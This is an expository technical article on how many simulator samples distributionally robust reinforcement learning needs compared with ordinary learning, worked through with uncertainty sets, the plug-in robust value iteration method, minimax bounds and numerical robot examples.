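# The sample cost of distributional robustness in reinforcement learning

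## Robust and ordinary policies learned from the same simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner takes a series of actions, observing the result and collecting a reward after each one. It tries to find a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. Training often takes place in a simulator because experiments with real robots or patients are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. But no simulator copies the world exactly, and a rule tuned to the simulator can fail when the real world differs slightly. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning tries to prevent this. It still draws all its data from one simulated environment, but it scores each rule by its worst performance over a set of environments close to the simulated one.

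Finding a good robust rule could take more simulated samples than finding a good ordinary one, and theorists have spent several years working out how many more. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the robust problem requires no more samples than the ordinary one under one common measure of closeness between environments, but can require many more under another.

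### Decisions under known probabilities

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions available in each. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the process then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities form the transition kernel P. Each pair (s,a) has its own row of the kernel, which is a probability distribution over the S possible next states. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter and also the largest total discounted reward that any policy can earn.

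A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value V(s; π, P) is the total discounted reward it earns on average when the process starts in s and moves according to P. For example, suppose a robot is either upright or fallen. A fallen robot stays down and earns nothing. An upright robot can walk, which earns 1 per step but keeps it upright with probability only 0.9, or shuffle, which earns 0.6 per step and always keeps it upright. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Starting upright, the value of always walking satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 5.26. The value of always shuffling satisfies V = 0.6 + 0.9 × V, so V is 6, and shuffling is the better policy.

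Both calculations are instances of the Bellman equation, which in general form reads

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. Its only solution is the optimal value, and choosing a maximising action in every state gives an optimal policy. Anyone who knows P can solve the equation by value iteration: start from any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat. Each round shrinks the error by at least the factor γ.

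### Scoring a policy by its worst case

Now let the real floor be more slippery than the simulated one. Call the simulator's kernel the nominal kernel P⁰. The uncertainty set contains every kernel whose rows all lie within a distance σ of the corresponding rows of P⁰, and σ is its radius. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst kernel in the set:

V_σ(s; π) = min over P in the set of V(s; π, P).

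An optimal robust policy has the highest possible robust value in every state. A policy is ε-optimal in the robust sense if its robust value is within ε of the best possible in every state. An MDP in which policies are scored by their robust value is called a robust MDP, and setting σ to zero gives back the ordinary MDP.

Such a set can address either of two concerns, which are easily confused. The first is misspecification, meaning that the simulator differs from the place where the robot will work. This motivates Shi and colleagues, who warn that a policy learned in an idealised environment might fail catastrophically after small changes. Here σ expresses how far reality may differ from the simulator. More simulated data does not reduce σ, so a designer who knew P⁰ exactly would still want the robust policy.

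The other worry is sampling error. With 100 simulated steps of walking, the estimate of the robot's chance of staying upright has a standard error of 0.03. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) identify misestimated parameters as a cause of badly performing policies, and robust MDPs as a remedy. But an uncertainty set that guards only against sampling error should shrink as data accumulate. After 10,000 steps the standard error is 0.003, and in the limit the ordinary policy is the right one. The sample cost of robustness concerns misspecification, so σ stays fixed while the number of samples grows, and the target is the best robust policy for that σ.

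### Three ways to measure distance

The "distance" between two rows is still undefined. Most of the literature uses one of three measures. Below, p denotes a candidate row and p⁰ the nominal one.

- **Total variation** is half the sum over next states of |p(s′) − p⁰(s′)|. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two rows give to any one event. Leaving out the factor one half would double every radius.
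- **Chi-square divergence** is the sum of (p(s′) − p⁰(s′))² / p⁰(s′). It has no upper limit.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is the sum of p(s′) log(p(s′)/p⁰(s′)), with the natural logarithm. It has no upper limit either.

The nominal row for walking is 0.9 upright and 0.1 fallen, and a slippery floor changes it to 0.8 and 0.2. The total variation distance between the two rows is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The chi-square divergence is 0.01/0.9 + 0.01/0.1, or about 0.111, and the KL divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log 2, or about 0.044. These values fit the general rule, given by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph on sample requirements, that twice the squared total variation is at most the KL divergence, which is at most the chi-square divergence.

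The measures differ in how they treat rare events. If the nominal chance of falling were 0.01 and the slippery floor raised it to 0.11, total variation would still be 0.1, because it measures only how much probability moves. The chi-square divergence would be about 1.01, nine times as large as before, because the squared change is divided by a small nominal probability. KL would rise to about 0.17. If the nominal chance is exactly zero, no chi-square or KL set of finite radius contains a kernel in which the event happens, but a total variation set does.

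The choice of uncertainty set can change which policy is best for the robot, even when two sets give walking the same robust value. In a total variation set of radius 0.1, the worst kernel lowers both chances of staying upright by 0.1, to 0.8 for walking and 0.9 for shuffling. The robust value of walking is 1/(1 − 0.72), about 3.57, and that of shuffling is 0.6/(1 − 0.81), about 3.16. Walking becomes the better policy because the set includes floors on which even a shuffling robot can fall, so it is better to earn the full reward while still upright. In a chi-square set of radius 1/9, the robust value of walking is also 3.57. But a shuffling robot never falls under the nominal model, so it never falls under any kernel in the set, and shuffling is better because it keeps its value of 6.

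### Why the worst case must split into rows

The robot's worst cases were easy to find because each row could deteriorate without regard to the others. This property is sa-rectangularity: the uncertainty set is a product of separate sets, one for each state–action pair, so that any permitted choice for one row can go with any permitted choice for another. Making one row as bad as possible then never restricts how bad the next can be. The search for the worst kernel breaks into SA small searches, each of which looks only one step ahead, and the result is a robust Bellman equation:

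V_σ(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ min over p of Σ p(s′) V_σ(s′) ],

where p ranges over the distributions within σ of the nominal row for (s,a). Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, established this equation in 2005. They also showed that some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, and that repeated substitution still shrinks the error by the factor γ. The inner minimum looks expensive, but a dual formula reduces it to a search over a single number.

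When one unknown quantity governs several rows, the row-by-row calculation can greatly underestimate a policy's value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a model with a starting state, a good state that gives a reward of 1 and a bad state that gives none, both of which lead back to the start. From the start, one action reaches the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything between 0 and 1. A policy that chooses between the actions with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, and with γ at 0.9 its value from the start is about 2.37. The row-by-row calculation gives a value of zero because it sets p to 0 for the first action and to 1 for the second, although p must be the same for both.

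If the set has no structure, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that only two kinds of set allow step-by-step calculation for all rewards: sa-rectangular sets and the somewhat larger class of s-rectangular sets, which allow links between the actions within one state. These sets make the calculation easier but the results more pessimistic. An sa-rectangular set, for example, allows the most slippery floor for walking and the most slippery floor for shuffling to occur together, along with the worst floor in every other room.

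### Samples from the nominal model

The learner has access to P⁰ only through a generative model, an idealised simulator that Kearns and Singh introduced in the 1990s. Given any state and action, the simulator returns an independent next state drawn from the corresponding row of P⁰. The usual scheme draws N samples for each state-action pair, or NSA in total. The learner is also given the rewards, the discount factor and, in the robust case, the shape and radius of the uncertainty set.

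Real data rarely come from a simulator that can sample any state. A physical robot cannot be placed in any state at will, and a learner that must find its own way to the informative states has a harder task. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this idealised setting exposes the basic statistical limits even where no simulator exists. It also lets the ordinary learner and the robust learner work from the same table of samples, all drawn from P⁰. The two learners differ only in how their policies are scored, so any difference in the number of samples they need is due to robustness alone.

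### The ordinary benchmark

The yardstick for every comparison is the number of samples an ordinary learner needs to find an ε-optimal policy with high probability. Up to constants and logarithms, that number is

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²).

The bound is minimax, meaning that this many samples suffice for every MDP of the given size and no method can succeed with substantially fewer on the hardest of them. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is one hundredth of the largest possible value, the formula gives ten billion samples, or a million for each state-action pair. Halving ε multiplies the requirement by four, and doubling the effective horizon at the same ε multiplies it by eight. The requirement grows only linearly with the number of states, although the kernel has about S²A unknown entries, so a learner can find a good policy with too little data to estimate the whole kernel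 accurately.

Chen and colleagues explain why the simplest calculation, which gives an exponent of 4, overestimates the number of samples needed. When a row is estimated from N samples, the average value of the next state is off by about the standard deviation of that value divided by √N. That standard deviation can be as large as 1/(1−γ), the full range of values. The errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, so the total can reach 1/((1−γ)²√N), and reducing it to ε takes N of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). This calculation assumes the greatest possible uncertainty at every step, which no process has. For example, a robot that can lose everything by falling can fall only once. In general, the discounted sum of the variances of the next state's value along a path is at most about 1/(1−γ)², the largest possible variance of the total discounted reward. Over 1/(1−γ) steps, the variance therefore averages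 1/(1−γ) per step, which gives a typical standard deviation of 1/√(1−γ). The accumulated error is then about 1/((1−γ)^1.5 √N), and N drops to order 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

The example of a robot that can only walk shows that the exponent cannot fall below 3. If the robot stays upright with probability p, its value is 1/(1−γp). When its chance of falling, 1−p, is of the same order as 1−γ, changing p by a small amount α changes the value by about α/(1−γ)². Two robots whose values differ by ε therefore have chances of falling that differ by about (1−γ)²ε. The number of draws needed to tell them apart is the variance of one draw, about 1−γ, divided by the square of that difference, which again gives 1/((1−γ)³ε²). Chen and colleagues extend this two-state argument to S states and A actions by hiding one slightly better action among many, so the learner must use as many draws on each state-action pair as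 on any other.

### How the benchmark was settled

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) established the cubic rate in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, which gave matching upper and lower bounds for estimating the optimal value of each action. Accurate value estimates do not guarantee an equally good policy, because a policy based on slightly wrong values can lose far more than the error in any one of them. The 2013 journal paper by Azar, Munos and Kappen also covered policies, but only when the total number of samples exceeded about S²A/(1−γ)². In the example with 1,000 states, this threshold is a hundred billion samples, ten times what the benchmark requires at ε = 1.

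Chen and colleagues recount how later work lowered the threshold. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) lowered it to SA/(1−γ)², or a hundred million samples in the example. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2020) reached SA/(1−γ), or one million, below which no method can do better than guessing. Its algorithm added small random perturbations to the rewards, but Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that this step is unnecessary. All these results concern essentially the same simple method, which counts transitions, treats the observed frequencies as the true kernel, and solves the resulting MDP.

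Zurek and Chen have since removed the last extra logarithmic factors in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026). For learners that fix in advance how often to query each state-action pair, they proved upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor, at SA log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. They also report gaps in the 2013 proof of the lower bound, but the benchmark still holds because they give a new proof and Chen and colleagues give another by a different method. For learners that choose each query based on earlier answers, the best lower bound in Zurek and Chen's survey has the same main term with a smaller logarithm.

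The benchmark holds only up to a constant, and the constants in Zurek and Chen's upper and lower bounds, put on the same scale, differ by a factor of nearly a hundred million. The benchmark is reliable for how the sample requirement grows with the horizon, the accuracy and the size of the problem, but it is too loose for estimating how many samples an actual experiment needs.

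## How the price of robustness is measured

An ordinary learner and a robust learner can work from the same table of simulator samples, so the natural comparison is how large the table has to be for each. Fix the number of states and actions, the discount factor γ and the accuracy ε. Let N_nom be the minimax sample complexity of the ordinary problem, and N_rob that of the robust problem for a given shape and radius of the uncertainty set. The price of robustness is the ratio

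N_rob / N_nom.

A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99 needs about ten billion samples at ε = 1. A price of 10 would raise that to a hundred billion, and a price of one half would lower it to five billion. Chen and colleagues use the phrase "statistical price of robustness", and Shi and colleagues ask whether robustness carries a "statistical premium".

The robust and ordinary learners must have the same data source and the same ε when the ratio of their sample requirements is calculated. If the robust learner had to explore a live environment while the ordinary learner could query a simulator, the ratio would combine the extra samples needed for exploration with those needed for robustness. Because the number of samples grows as 1/ε², allowing the robust learner an error of 2ε would cut its requirement to a quarter, which could hide a fourfold increase due to robustness.

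### Lost reward and extra computation

The phrase "price of robustness" has an older meaning. In Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 article of that title, on linear optimisation, it is what a planner gives up in expected conditions for protection against unexpected ones. In reinforcement learning, this is the reward that a robust policy loses when the nominal model turns out to be right. With a total variation set of radius 0.1, the robust choice for the robot that can walk or shuffle is to walk. If the floor is no more slippery than the simulated one, walking is worth 5.26 and shuffling 6, so the robot loses 0.74, or about 12 per cent. With a chi-square set of radius 1/9, shuffling is best under both the robust and the nominal criteria, so the robot loses nothing. The number of samples needed can follow the opposite pattern, because total variation sets never need substantially more samples than the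 ordinary problem, while chi-square sets can need many times more.

A theorem by Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limits the reward lost by using the robust policy instead of the ordinary one. For a total variation set, the robust value of any policy is within 2γσ/(1−γ)² of its nominal value. The robust policy's nominal value is at least its robust value, which is at least the ordinary policy's robust value. The ordinary policy's robust value is within 2γσ/(1−γ)² of the best nominal value, so the loss cannot exceed that amount. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.001, the limit is 0.18. With σ = 0.1 it is 18, which is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 10. More data does not reduce this loss, since it is a property of the best robust policy itself.

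Panaganti and Kalathil (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that an optimal policy that ignores robustness can perform as badly in the worst case as a random policy, even when a robust policy does much better.

Robustness also adds computation, because each round of value iteration must find the worst row for every state-action pair. But the number of rounds stays about the same, and no round needs new samples. Panaganti and Kalathil's formula shows that about 1,100 rounds are enough in the example with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The minimax definition does not include computing time, so an uncertainty set without rectangular structure could need few extra samples and still give a problem that no known method can solve in reasonable time.

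### What upper and lower bounds prove

Nobody can compute N_rob directly, because it depends on every possible method and every MDP of the given size. Theorists instead derive upper and lower bounds on it.

Researchers prove an upper bound by choosing one method and showing that a certain number of samples is enough for it to succeed on every MDP in the class, with at most a small probability δ of failure on each. The number of samples truly required cannot be higher, but it may be far lower, because the method may waste samples or the proof may be loose.

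Researchers prove a lower bound by constructing problems that are hard to tell apart. Shi and colleagues, for example, build two robust MDPs with slightly different nominal kernels and different optimal actions. Below a certain number of samples, the data from the two look so alike that any method, even one with unlimited computing power, has at least a one-in-eight chance of missing the target accuracy on one of them. The true requirement is at least this number, but it may be far higher, because someone may later construct a harder pair.

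Write U for an upper bound and L for a lower bound. Then

L_rob / U_nom ≤ price ≤ U_rob / L_nom.

Proving that the price of robustness exceeds one requires a robust lower bound above the nominal upper bound, and proving that it is at most one requires a robust upper bound no larger than the nominal lower bound. The nominal bounds U_nom and L_nom both match the benchmark SA/((1−γ)³ε²) up to a constant, so in practice both proofs compare a robust bound with the benchmark. If the robust upper bound is above the benchmark and the robust lower bound is below it, the bounds don't determine whether the price exceeds one.

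### The bounds of 2021 and 2022

The first detailed bounds left the question in exactly that state. Panaganti and Kalathil and Yang and colleagues worked on the problem at about the same time, and both analysed the robust version of the simple counting method, which solves the robust problem around the observed frequencies. For total variation sets, Panaganti and Kalathil proved that

S²A / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

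samples are enough, up to constants and logarithms. The table gives this and the other bounds as multiples of the nominal benchmark, so an entry of 1 means that the robust problem needs as many samples as the ordinary one. In the last row, p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability of the nominal kernel.

| Uncertainty set | Upper bound, Panaganti and Kalathil | Upper bound, Yang and colleagues | Lower bound, Yang and colleagues |
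|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | S/(1−γ) | S/((1−γ)σ²) | smaller of 1 and ((1−γ)/σ)⁴ |
| Chi-square | S(1+σ)/(1−γ) | S(1+σ)²/((1−γ)(√(1+σ)−1)²) | smaller of 1 and (1−γ)/σ |
| KL | exponential in 1/(1−γ) | S/((1−γ)σ²p_min²) | no explicit formula |

With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, Panaganti and Kalathil's total variation bound is 100,000 times the benchmark. At σ = 0.1, Yang and colleagues' lower bound is one ten-thousandth of the benchmark. The true sample requirement could therefore have been anywhere from 1/10,000 of the benchmark to 100,000 times it. Shi and colleagues later pointed out that, for total variation and chi-square sets, every earlier upper bound was above the nominal requirement and every lower bound was at or below it, so it was unclear whether robust problems were harder or easier than nominal ones.

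The extra factor of S in the upper bounds came from the method of proof. The learner estimates the kernel and the values from the same samples, so the standard inequalities for averages, which assume a fixed value function, do not apply directly. Both papers instead show that the estimate is accurate for every possible value function at once. They cover the space of value functions with a fine grid whose number of points is exponential in S. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, and so in proportion to S. Panaganti and Kalathil attributed both of their extra factors, S and 1/(1−γ), to this argument and wrote that it was not clear whether these factors were fundamental to the problem.

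In discussing very small radii, Yang and colleagues had already applied the same kind of argument to the ordinary problem, and it gave S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) there too. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, the argument overstates the ordinary requirement by the same factor of 100,000. This surplus appears without robustness, so it cannot be a cost of robustness. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge a defect in their upper bounds, which grow without limit as σ shrinks to zero even though the robust problem then approaches the ordinary one.

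The lower bounds came from a process with two states and one action, like a robot that can only walk. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot stays upright with probability of about 0.99 per step. Its nominal value is 50. In a total variation set of radius 0.1, the worst kernel lowers the chance of staying upright to about 0.89, and the robust value is only 8.4. A small extra chance of falling lowers the value less when the robot is already likely to fall soon, so the robust value is less sensitive to the probability that the learner has to estimate. Estimating the robust value to within a given ε therefore takes about 1,250 times fewer samples than estimating the nominal value.

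Yang and colleagues concluded from their bounds that a robust MDP can need fewer samples than an ordinary one when the uncertainty set is large. This is correct for total variation but wrong for chi-square sets. Their lower bounds fall as σ grows in both cases, but a falling lower bound shows only that one particular construction has become easy, and some other MDP could still be hard. A later matching upper bound confirmed the conclusion for total variation. For chi-square sets, later bounds show that the true requirement never drops substantially below the nominal one and can rise far above it.

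The opposite mistake is to infer from a larger upper bound that a problem needs more samples. Yang and colleagues complain that an earlier bound for KL sets, which was exponential in the effective horizon, had created a "misconception" that robust problems are exponentially harder than ordinary ones. Their own bound for KL sets is polynomial in the horizon and also depends on p_min. Yet they present it as a finding that problems with s-rectangular sets need more samples than problems with the less general (s,a)-rectangular sets. Their evidence is that their upper bounds for s-rectangular sets are larger, by a factor of A for total variation and KL and A² for chi-square, but a comparison of two upper bounds cannot establish this. The bounds are larger because the best policy may be random, so the proof has to cover a continuum of policies.

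### What the ratio leaves out

Even when the upper and lower bounds match, they do so only up to constant and logarithmic factors, which can be huge. In the example with 1,000 states, Panaganti and Kalathil's full theorem requires about 1,900 times as many samples as the simplified formula for the method to succeed with probability 0.9. The total variation lower bound of Shi and colleagues includes a constant no larger than about 1/95,000. A proof that the price of robustness is "at most one" therefore means that it is at most some constant. The theory can show that the price grows with the horizon, the radius or the number of states, but a constant twofold or even tenfold increase in samples could go undetected.

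Each theorem also holds only for a certain range of ε. With γ = 0.99, values can be as large as 100, and the nominal benchmark applies to every ε up to 100. For total variation with σ = 0.25, the upper bound of Shi and colleagues applies only up to ε = 2 and their lower bound only up to about 0.05, so only the upper bound is available at ε = 1. The same ε can also be stricter in one problem than in the other. For the robot with a nominal value of 50 and a robust value of 8.4, an error of 1 is 2 per cent of the nominal value and 12 per cent of the robust value.

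The ratio is a poor guide to any particular simulator, because it compares the hardest robust problem of a given size with the hardest ordinary problem of that size, and the two may have quite different nominal kernels. If every action in a simulator has a deterministic outcome, one sample of each state-action pair reproduces the kernel exactly, and the counting method then finds the best policy, robust or ordinary, whatever the uncertainty set. Experiments on typical problems cannot measure the ratio either. Yang and colleagues ran robust value iteration on a randomly generated MDP with 20 states and 10 actions, and the error shrank as the number of samples grew, but a random MDP is unlikely to be the hardest of its size.

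A radius means different things for different divergences. The L1 distance, which Yang and colleagues use, is twice the total variation distance. Confusing the two changes their lower bound by a factor of 16, because the bound depends on the fourth power of the radius. No such conversion exists between total variation and chi-square. A total variation set of radius 0.1 can raise the probability of any event by up to 0.1. A chi-square set of radius 1 can raise an event's probability from 0.5 to 1, but from 0.0001 only to about 0.01. Comparing the sample requirements of the two sets at the same radius σ therefore does not compare equal levels of robustness.

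A larger uncertainty set does not always require more samples. Every chi-square set of radius σ lies inside the total variation set of radius √(σ/2) around the same kernel, but the chi-square set can require more samples.

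## The plug-in algorithm and how estimation error enters it

A chi-square set can need more samples than a total variation set that contains it, because the same sampling error can shift the chi-square set's worst case much further. The five steps of distributionally robust value iteration (DRVI), the method that Shi and colleagues analyse, show how this happens. DRVI is a plug-in method, which is another name for the counting approach.

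1. Draw N next states from the simulator for every state–action pair.
2. For each pair (s,a), compute the fraction of the N draws that ended in each next state. These fractions form the empirical kernel.
3. Put an uncertainty set around each row of the empirical kernel, with the same shape and radius σ as the set around the true row.
4. Start with V(s) = 0 in every state. In each round, compute Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′) for every pair, where p ranges over the set around the estimated row. Then replace V(s) by the largest Q(s,a) in that state.
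5. After T rounds, return the greedy policy, which picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) in each state.

The radius in step 3 stays at σ however few samples there are, because DRVI adds no margin for sampling error.

Suppose the robot that can walk or shuffle falls in 12 of 100 simulated steps of walking, with γ = 0.9 and a total variation set of radius 0.1. The estimated chance of staying upright when walking is 0.88, so the worst case is 0.78. Shuffling never fails in the simulator, so its worst case is 0.9. The first round gives walking a value of 1 and shuffling 0.6, the second gives 1.70 and 1.41, and the value of being upright converges to 3.36. This is below the true robust value of 3.57, but DRVI still correctly chooses to walk. With 15 or more falls, it would choose to shuffle and lose 0.41 of robust value. The true chance of falling is 0.1, so the probability of this is about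 7 per cent.

### Convergence and the choice of planner

DRVI converges for the same reason as ordinary value iteration. Suppose two value functions differ by at most 1 in every state. Their averages under any one row then differ by at most 1, and so do their lowest averages over the uncertainty set. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γ, and taking the best action cannot increase it. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) gives this argument, which works for any rectangular uncertainty set.

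The values start within 1/(1−γ) of the solution, so after t rounds they are within γ^t/(1−γ). Shi and colleagues show that the greedy policy then falls short of the best policy for the empirical model by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the remaining error. With γ = 0.99, about 1,200 rounds bring this shortfall below 0.1, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 230 more. Their theorems give the number of rounds as a constant times log(N/(1−γ)). Their error bound implies a further factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 in this example, but omitting it affects only the computing time.

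Any other planner that solves the empirical problem accurately enough would work as well as DRVI. Chen and colleagues allow the policy to fall short of optimal in the empirical model by an amount of order (1−γ)²/N for total variation and 1/N² for chi-square, ignoring logarithms. With γ = 0.99 and a million draws per pair, these tolerances are 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹², which DRVI reaches in about 3,300 and 3,700 rounds, leaving constants aside. For total variation sets, *Dynamic programming subject to total variation distance ambiguity* (2015) offers a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. More computation can make the planning error arbitrarily small, but reducing the error in the empirical kernel requires more samples.

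### The worst case as a search over one number

In a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, each round of DRVI has to solve 10,000 minimisation problems, each over 1,000 probabilities. Duality turns each of them into a search over a single number α, which lies between the smallest and the largest entry of V. Let V_α be the value function clipped at α, so that every value above α becomes α. For total variation,

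min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′) = max over α of [ Σ p⁰(s′) V_α(s′) − σ(α − min V) ].

The worst row moves probability σ from the best next states to the worst one. Suppose a robot's next state is upright, crouching or fallen, with values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.2. With σ = 0.1, the worst row moves 0.05 from upright and 0.05 from crouching to fallen, which lowers the average value from 5 to 4.2. In the formula, the best α is 6. Clipping at 6 reduces the value of upright to 6 and gives an average of 4.8. Subtracting the penalty 0.1 × (6 − 0), for moving probability 0.1 from value 6 to value 0, gives 4.2 again. Setting α to 10 would give only 4.0, because the penalty would then correspond to moving probability 0.1 from upright, which has only 0.05.

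If the best next state has probability at least σ, no clipping is necessary, and the penalty is σ times the span of V, which is the difference between its best and worst values. The recursions in *Dynamic programming subject to total variation distance ambiguity* also contain a term for this difference.

For chi-square sets the formula is

min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′) = max over α of [ Σ p⁰(s′) V_α(s′) − √(σ Var(V_α)) ],

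where Var is the variance of the next state's clipped value under p⁰. The penalty is √σ times the standard deviation of that value. It comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a row at chi-square divergence σ can change the average value by at most √σ standard deviations. To lower the average by that much, the worst row changes each probability by a percentage proportional to how far the state's value lies from the average.

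With the same three outcomes and σ = 1/9, the variance is 7 and the penalty is √(7/9), or about 0.88, so the worst average is about 4.12. The probability of being upright falls from 0.05 to 0.019, the probability of crouching falls from 0.75 to 0.655, and the probability of having fallen rises from 0.2 to 0.326. With σ = 1, the proportional rule would give the upright state a negative probability. Clipping prevents this by reducing that probability only to zero. The best α is then about 7.3, and the worst average is about 2.42.

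The plug-in algorithm also works for KL sets. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses a convex dual problem specific to these sets.

### Errors in a single update

For a value function V fixed in advance and a state–action pair with true row p⁰ and estimated row p̂, Chen and colleagues compare the error that p̂ causes in one update of the ordinary problem with the error it causes in one update of the robust problem. In the ordinary problem, the error is |Σ (p̂ − p⁰) V|, which is linear in the estimation error, so doubling every difference between p̂ and p⁰ doubles it. In the robust problem, the error is the gap between the minimum over the set around p̂ and the minimum over the set around p⁰. This gap is generally not linear in the estimation error and often has no simple formula.

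In the dual formula for total variation, the penalty σ(α − min V) contains no probabilities, so for any given α it cancels when we compare p̂ with p⁰. The robust error is therefore at most the largest value, over α, of |Σ (p̂ − p⁰) V_α|, which is an ordinary linear error for a clipped value function. Clipping never increases the variance. Up to a logarithm, Shi and colleagues bound the one-step error by the standard deviation of V under p⁰ divided by √N, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. The same bound holds for the ordinary problem.

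The chi-square penalty depends on the row, so the robust error has the same linear part plus up to √σ times the error in the estimated standard deviation of V_α. Shi and colleagues bound the total by a multiple of √((1+σ)/N)/(1−γ), up to a logarithm. Unlike the total variation bound, this one does not shrink when the next state's value is almost certain.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the sets' shapes. A total variation set has almost the same shape wherever its centre lies, so a small error in the centre moves the set by about the same amount. A chi-square set is narrow in the direction of a rare outcome and wider in that of a common one, so an error in the centre also changes its width.

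The argument so far assumes that V is fixed in advance, but DRVI computes its values from the same samples it uses to estimate the kernel. Shi and colleagues handle this dependence with a leave-one-out argument instead of the earlier grid over all value functions, which added a factor of S to the sample requirement. For each state s, they build an auxiliary problem in which s always leads back to itself and gives a fixed reward u. With the right u, this problem has the same optimal values as the empirical one. For any fixed u, the auxiliary problem uses none of the samples drawn at s, so its values are independent of those samples and the standard inequalities apply. Because the right u depends on the data, the proof has to cover a range of u as well as a range of α, but a grid over these two numbers adds only logarithmic factors to the sample requirement.

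### A rare bad outcome

An example with only two outcomes shows that the larger chi-square error is real and not a result of loose bounds. The numbers are original arithmetic and come from none of the papers. Suppose that a robot falls with nominal probability p at each step and otherwise stays upright. In a total variation set, the worst-case probability of falling is

p + σ.

The chi-square divergence of a row with falling probability q is (q − p)²/(p(1−p)). Setting this equal to σ gives a worst-case probability of

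p + √(σp(1−p)).

Both formulas hold as long as the result is at most 1.

With σ = 0.1 for total variation and σ = 1 for chi-square, the two sets give nearly the same protection at p = 0.01, since each has a worst-case probability of about 0.11. If p rises by 0.01 to 0.02, the total variation worst case also rises by 0.01, to 0.12, while the chi-square worst case rises by about 0.05, to 0.16.

The slope of the chi-square formula gives the amplification for small errors:

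1 + √σ(1−2p) / (2√(p(1−p))).

Shi and colleagues use the equivalent formula for the probability of the good outcome in their lower-bound proof. For small p, the slope is about √(σ/p)/2. At p = 0.01 and σ = 1, this approximation gives 5, while the exact formula gives 5.9. At p = 0.0001, the slope is about 51. The amplification is large only for rare outcomes. With σ = 1, the slope falls to 1 as p approaches one half. For larger p, the set already includes a robot that falls at every step, so increasing p further has no effect.

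An estimate of p from N draws has a standard error of about √(p/N). Multiplying by the slope gives

√(σ/p)/2 × √(p/N) = ½√(σ/N).

The probability p cancels, so for chi-square the error in the worst-case probability stays about the same however rare the fall is. The steeper slope offsets the smaller sampling noise. For the ordinary problem and for total variation, a rarer fall means a smaller error in the probability. With σ = 1 and a million draws, the chi-square error is about 0.0005, while at p = 0.0001 the error in p itself is only 0.00001.

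The slope describes only the effect of small errors, so the calculation is unreliable when the sample contains few falls or none. With p = 0.01 and 100 draws, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no falls. The chi-square set around the estimate then contains no kernel in which the robot can fall, so DRVI assigns falling a probability of zero, although the true worst-case probability is 0.11. The total variation set around the same estimate still gives a worst-case probability of 0.1.

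### From one step to the whole horizon

Each update uses values that already contain the errors of earlier updates, so the errors accumulate. Apart from the planning error, the returned policy's robust value falls short of the best policy's by at most the sum of the errors in the two policies' estimated robust values. Shi and colleagues bound each of these errors by the discounted sum of the one-step errors along a path that the policy follows under a worst-case kernel.

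If every one-step error is at most e, the sum is at most γe/(1−γ), so with γ = 0.99 a one-step error of 0.01 can grow to about 1. Shi and colleagues use this bound for chi-square sets. For total variation sets they obtain a smaller bound, because the standard deviations along a path cannot all be large. The sum of the standard deviations is at most √(8 × span)/(γ(1−γ)), where the span is that of the policy's value function under the kernel that generates the path. If the span is as large as 1/(1−γ), this bound depends on the horizon in the same way as in the ordinary problem. Large total variation sets reduce the span and therefore the accumulated error, even though their one-step bound is no better than the ordinary one.

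The two-outcome robot shows how much the accumulation matters. Suppose it earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.99. Its value is 1/(1 − γ(1−w)), where w is its nominal or worst-case probability of falling per step. The table gives the approximate standard error of the estimated value after a million simulated steps.

| Value estimated | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
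| Nominal | 0.25 | 0.097 |
| Robust, total variation, σ = 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.0008 |
| Robust, chi-square, σ = 1 | 0.042 | 1.26 |

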